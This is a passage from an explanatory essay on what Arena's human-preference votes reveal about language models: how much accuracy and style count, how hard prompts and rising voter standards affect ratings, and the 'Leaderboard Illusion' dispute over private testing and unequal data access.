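Arena's votes allow a more precise estimate of what people respond to. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 English comparisons between 105 models, from summer 2024 and spring and summer 2025. They had the language model GLM 5.2 score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and measured 13 features of style, such as length, tables and tone. They then estimated how much accuracy and each style feature add to an answer's log-odds of winning when the voter doesn't reject both answers.

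The estimate also includes a separate term for each model, which captures whatever voters like about its answers beyond measured accuracy and style. Fradkin and colleagues compared these terms with the models' scores on an early version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Ten more points on the index were associated with a term 0.12 higher. Everything else being equal, a model with that advantage would have a win probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.12)), or about 53%, which is equivalent to a lead of 21 rating points. The table compares this advantage with the effects of other differences between two answers, for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt.

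| Difference, with everything else equal | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Model scores ten points higher on the index | 53% |
| Answer contains a table | 54% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Answer is one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |

The 53% excludes the advantage a stronger model tends to get from writing more accurate and better-formatted answers, so it is not a forecast for two real models ten points apart. In a simpler version of the analysis, accounting for accuracy and style cut the effect of the index by about half. The index measures benchmark scores rather than size, so a larger model that scores no higher on benchmarks would gain nothing from this effect.

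One vote is weak evidence about a model, probably because accuracy varies so much between answers from the same model. Among the 20 models with the most answers, the average accuracy score ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, but differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. The other 91% was between answers from the same model. If two models' averages differed by a full point, and their scores varied independently and roughly normally, the better model would give the more accurate answer only about 60% of the time. Even a voter who judged accuracy perfectly would often choose the weaker model, because its answer would be the more accurate one.

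Voters also differ in how much they value accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy as the judge scored it, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Some of this spread may come from errors in the judge's scores.

To see how much tastes matter, the researchers simulated a service that knew each user's preferences and chose among ten models' answers. Its choices won 65% of the time against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, even though the models it chose averaged lower on the index (63 against 70). The users were also simulated, so the 65% depends on the estimated preferences being right. Still, a weaker model can be the better choice for a particular person, which an average win rate doesn't show.

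### Hard prompts

A prompt can separate two models only if one of them handles it better. Suppose the larger model gives a good answer with probability p_L and the smaller one with probability p_S. If a voter always picks a good answer over a bad one, and chooses at random when both are good or both are bad, then

larger model's win rate = 1/2 + (p_L − p_S) / 2

If the voter notices the difference in only a fraction v of cases and guesses in the rest, the second term shrinks to v(p_L − p_S)/2. The table uses invented numbers.

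| Prompt | p_L | p_S | Voter always notices | Voter notices 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Hard | 80% | 45% | 67.5% | 57.0% |
| Very hard | 10% | 4% | 53.0% | 51.2% |

The larger model's advantage is greatest on prompts that it can usually handle and the smaller model often can't, and it shrinks when both usually fail. Voters may also miss more mistakes on difficult prompts, since few people can check a proof or an unfamiliar point of law, so a wider gap in ability doesn't guarantee a wider gap in votes.

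Tests with known answers show that a larger model's lead can grow or shrink as the task gets harder. When models had to include a list of required words, GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.1 nano grew from 4 percentage points with 10 words to 43 with 100, then fell to 33 with 500.

The evidence from votes is less clear. In LMSYS's style-corrected rankings from August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B led GPT-4o mini by more places on hard prompts than on all prompts, but led Grok-2 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash by fewer. These rankings don't show that the gap generally widens on hard prompts, but they are too rough to rule it out, because two models can be many places apart and still have similar ratings.

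Besides difficulty, what the user wants from the answer also matters. Fradkin and colleagues gave each prompt a score that is high when the winning answers to similar prompts tend to be long and heavily formatted. When this score was one standard deviation higher, accuracy counted for 58% as much. On such prompts, an answer with perfect accuracy beat one scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy 54% of the time, down from 57%. If larger models win mainly by being right, their advantage should be harder to see on these prompts.

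### Voters who became harder to please

Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards on Arena rose over time, which complicates comparisons between a small new model and a large old one. From a log of 1.8 million votes, they kept the 1.26 million between models that had not changed, meaning open models with fixed weights and dated versions of closed ones. If voters later judge the same two models more harshly, changes in the models can't be the reason.

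Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the trend. The same voters, identified by network address, also became harsher, by 1.90 percentage points a month, so the rise did not come only from new visitors with higher standards. On the site as a whole, "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% of the total in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly.

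Chen and colleagues describe a voter as having a threshold that an answer must reach. The voter rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise picks the better one. A rising threshold makes voters reject both answers more often, but it need not change which answer they prefer. This fits the 2024 votes, in which the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about two thirds. It is impossible to tell from the vote log whether voters expected more or read more closely.

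A tie between an old model and a new one therefore doesn't mean they satisfied their users equally. If a small model from 2026 ties with a large model from 2024 in direct votes, people today find their answers about equally good, but they may be less satisfied with the small model than people in 2024 were with the large one.

The drift can also affect the ratings through the way they count votes. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie, which gives each model half a win. If the stronger model in a pair wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and 70% of votes are decisive, its overall score is 0.70 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 1/2 = 61.7%, a lead of 83 points. If only 56% are decisive, its score falls to 59.3% and its lead to 66 points, even though voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed. The share of decisive votes on unchanged pairs fell by about this much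 in the first seven and a half months of 2024. Ratings that count votes this way would understate gaps between models more in later periods than in earlier ones.

A site can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in its comparisons. For 18 unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in pairs that didn't include the given model reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. The log ends in August 2024, so we can't tell from it whether standards have kept rising.

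### Private testing and unequal access to data

Even if voters judge well, Arena's rules can distort the rankings their votes produce. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at Cohere and several universities and research institutes, accused Arena of this in 2025. The study covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere had its own models on Arena, and the researchers disclosed that they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than closed models did.

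"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly charges that Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Each measured rating is a version's true rating plus random error, so the highest of many is probably too high.

Arena replied that this effect is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar size. As a rule of thumb, a rating's standard error is 400/√N, or about 7 points for 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 16 points. That is well below the 76 points that a tenfold increase in size brings on compar:IA, but comparable to the 11 points on Google's chart of ten leading open models.

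Arena also objected to a much larger estimate, of over 100 points, because it came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. Willison found Arena's first reply, a tweet, disappointing because it didn't address developers' ability to pick the best score and leave the others unpublished. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

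New votes remove the effect of luck on a rating, but if the versions differ in style, the developer can release the one Arena's voters like best, and its higher rating will last. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But the gain may not carry over to other users or tasks.

The second dispute is about who receives the site's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that open models account for 40.9% of comparisons. The study counts fully open-source models separately, at another 8.9%, so its total for open models is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

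More data could help a developer train for the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write. In the researchers' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 205 rating points. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an automated judge, not human votes, so the result doesn't show that ratings on the site itself would rise as much. But Arena-Hard takes its questions from Arena, so the experiment suggests that familiarity with those prompts helps.

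Removing old models can also make ratings less reliable. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing without notice, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the 205 were open models. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. Once a model is removed, its rating depends on old votes, cast when visitors were writing different prompts. Arena said it would mark retired models more clearly.

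These disputes matter when estimating the effect of size because nearly all models with published sizes are open, and their developers had very unequal access to Arena. Google and Meta, which make the Gemma and Llama models, were among the heaviest users of private testing. Google's experience with Arena's voters could therefore explain part of Gemma 4 31B's high rating, but it can't explain all of it, since Gemma also beats the much larger GLM-5 on compar:IA.
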